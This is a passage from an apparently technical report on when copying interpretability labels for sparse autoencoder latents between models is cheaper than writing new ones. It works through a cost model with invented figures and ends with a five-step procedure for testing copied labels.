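Reusing a label saves work only if checking it is cheap enough. Suppose writing a new label costs c, checking a copied one costs v, and a share a of the copied labels pass. Every copied label needs a check, and the share 1 − a that fail also need new labels. The average cost per latent is v + (1 − a)c, compared with c for writing every label from scratch. Copying is cheaper when

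v + (1 − a)c < c, which simplifies to v < ac

Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing a label costs c = 10 cents, checking a copied one costs v = 2 cents, and there are 1,000 latents. Writing every label costs 100 dollars. If 60 per cent of the copies pass, copying costs 20 dollars for the checks and 40 dollars for new labels, which saves 40 dollars. If only 10 per cent pass, copying costs 110 dollars, 10 dollars more than writing every label. Copying breaks even when the share that passes is v/c, here 20 per cent. Any fixed cost of matching, such as running both models on the same text, reduces the saving.

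This comparison assumes that nobody checks the new labels. If they need the same check, writing from scratch costs c + v per latent and copying costs v + (1 − a)(c + v). Copying is then cheaper when

a > v / (c + v)

In the invented example, the break-even share falls to 17 per cent, but with real costs it can be much higher. In the more expensive of the two labelling estimates near the start, scoring cost nine times as much as writing, so at least 90 per cent of copied labels would have to pass for copying to break even. Even if all of them passed, copying would save only the 10 per cent spent on writing, so making the check cheaper would save far more than improving the matching.

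The results above do not provide a value for a, because Ognev and colleagues report average scores for transferred labels and not the share that passed in each new model. The 17.2 per cent in their table is the share of labels that were clear enough to try. A pilot test on a few hundred latents would give an estimate of a for a particular pair of models. It could also show how the pass rate changes with activation correlation, so that users copy labels only for latents whose expected pass rate is above break-even.

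### A procedure for reusing labels

The evidence supports treating each copied label as a candidate and testing it in roughly the following order.

1. Find the counterpart. After fine-tuning, this is the latent with the same number in the old SAE. For separate SAEs, use activation correlation on a large sample of shared text. Leave out labels that scored badly on their original latents, and pairs with correlations too low to justify a check.
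2. Test the label on text that the new model will actually process. Include passages from the new latent's weak activations as well as its strong ones, passages where only the old latent was active, and near misses that fit the label but might not activate the latent. Report errors on activating and non-activating passages separately, and compare them with the label's errors on its original latent.
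3. If the label will guide steering or explain the model's outputs, test those effects in the new model. Compare the latent with random latents at the same strength, and check that the text stays coherent. For a search tool that only needs to know when a latent is active, this step is unnecessary.
4. Write new labels for the failures from the new latent's own activations. Where the old label is only too broad or too narrow, a small correction may be enough.
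5. Store the result of each test with its label, including the text and the model, so that a label with evidence only about inputs does not later pass for a description of effects.
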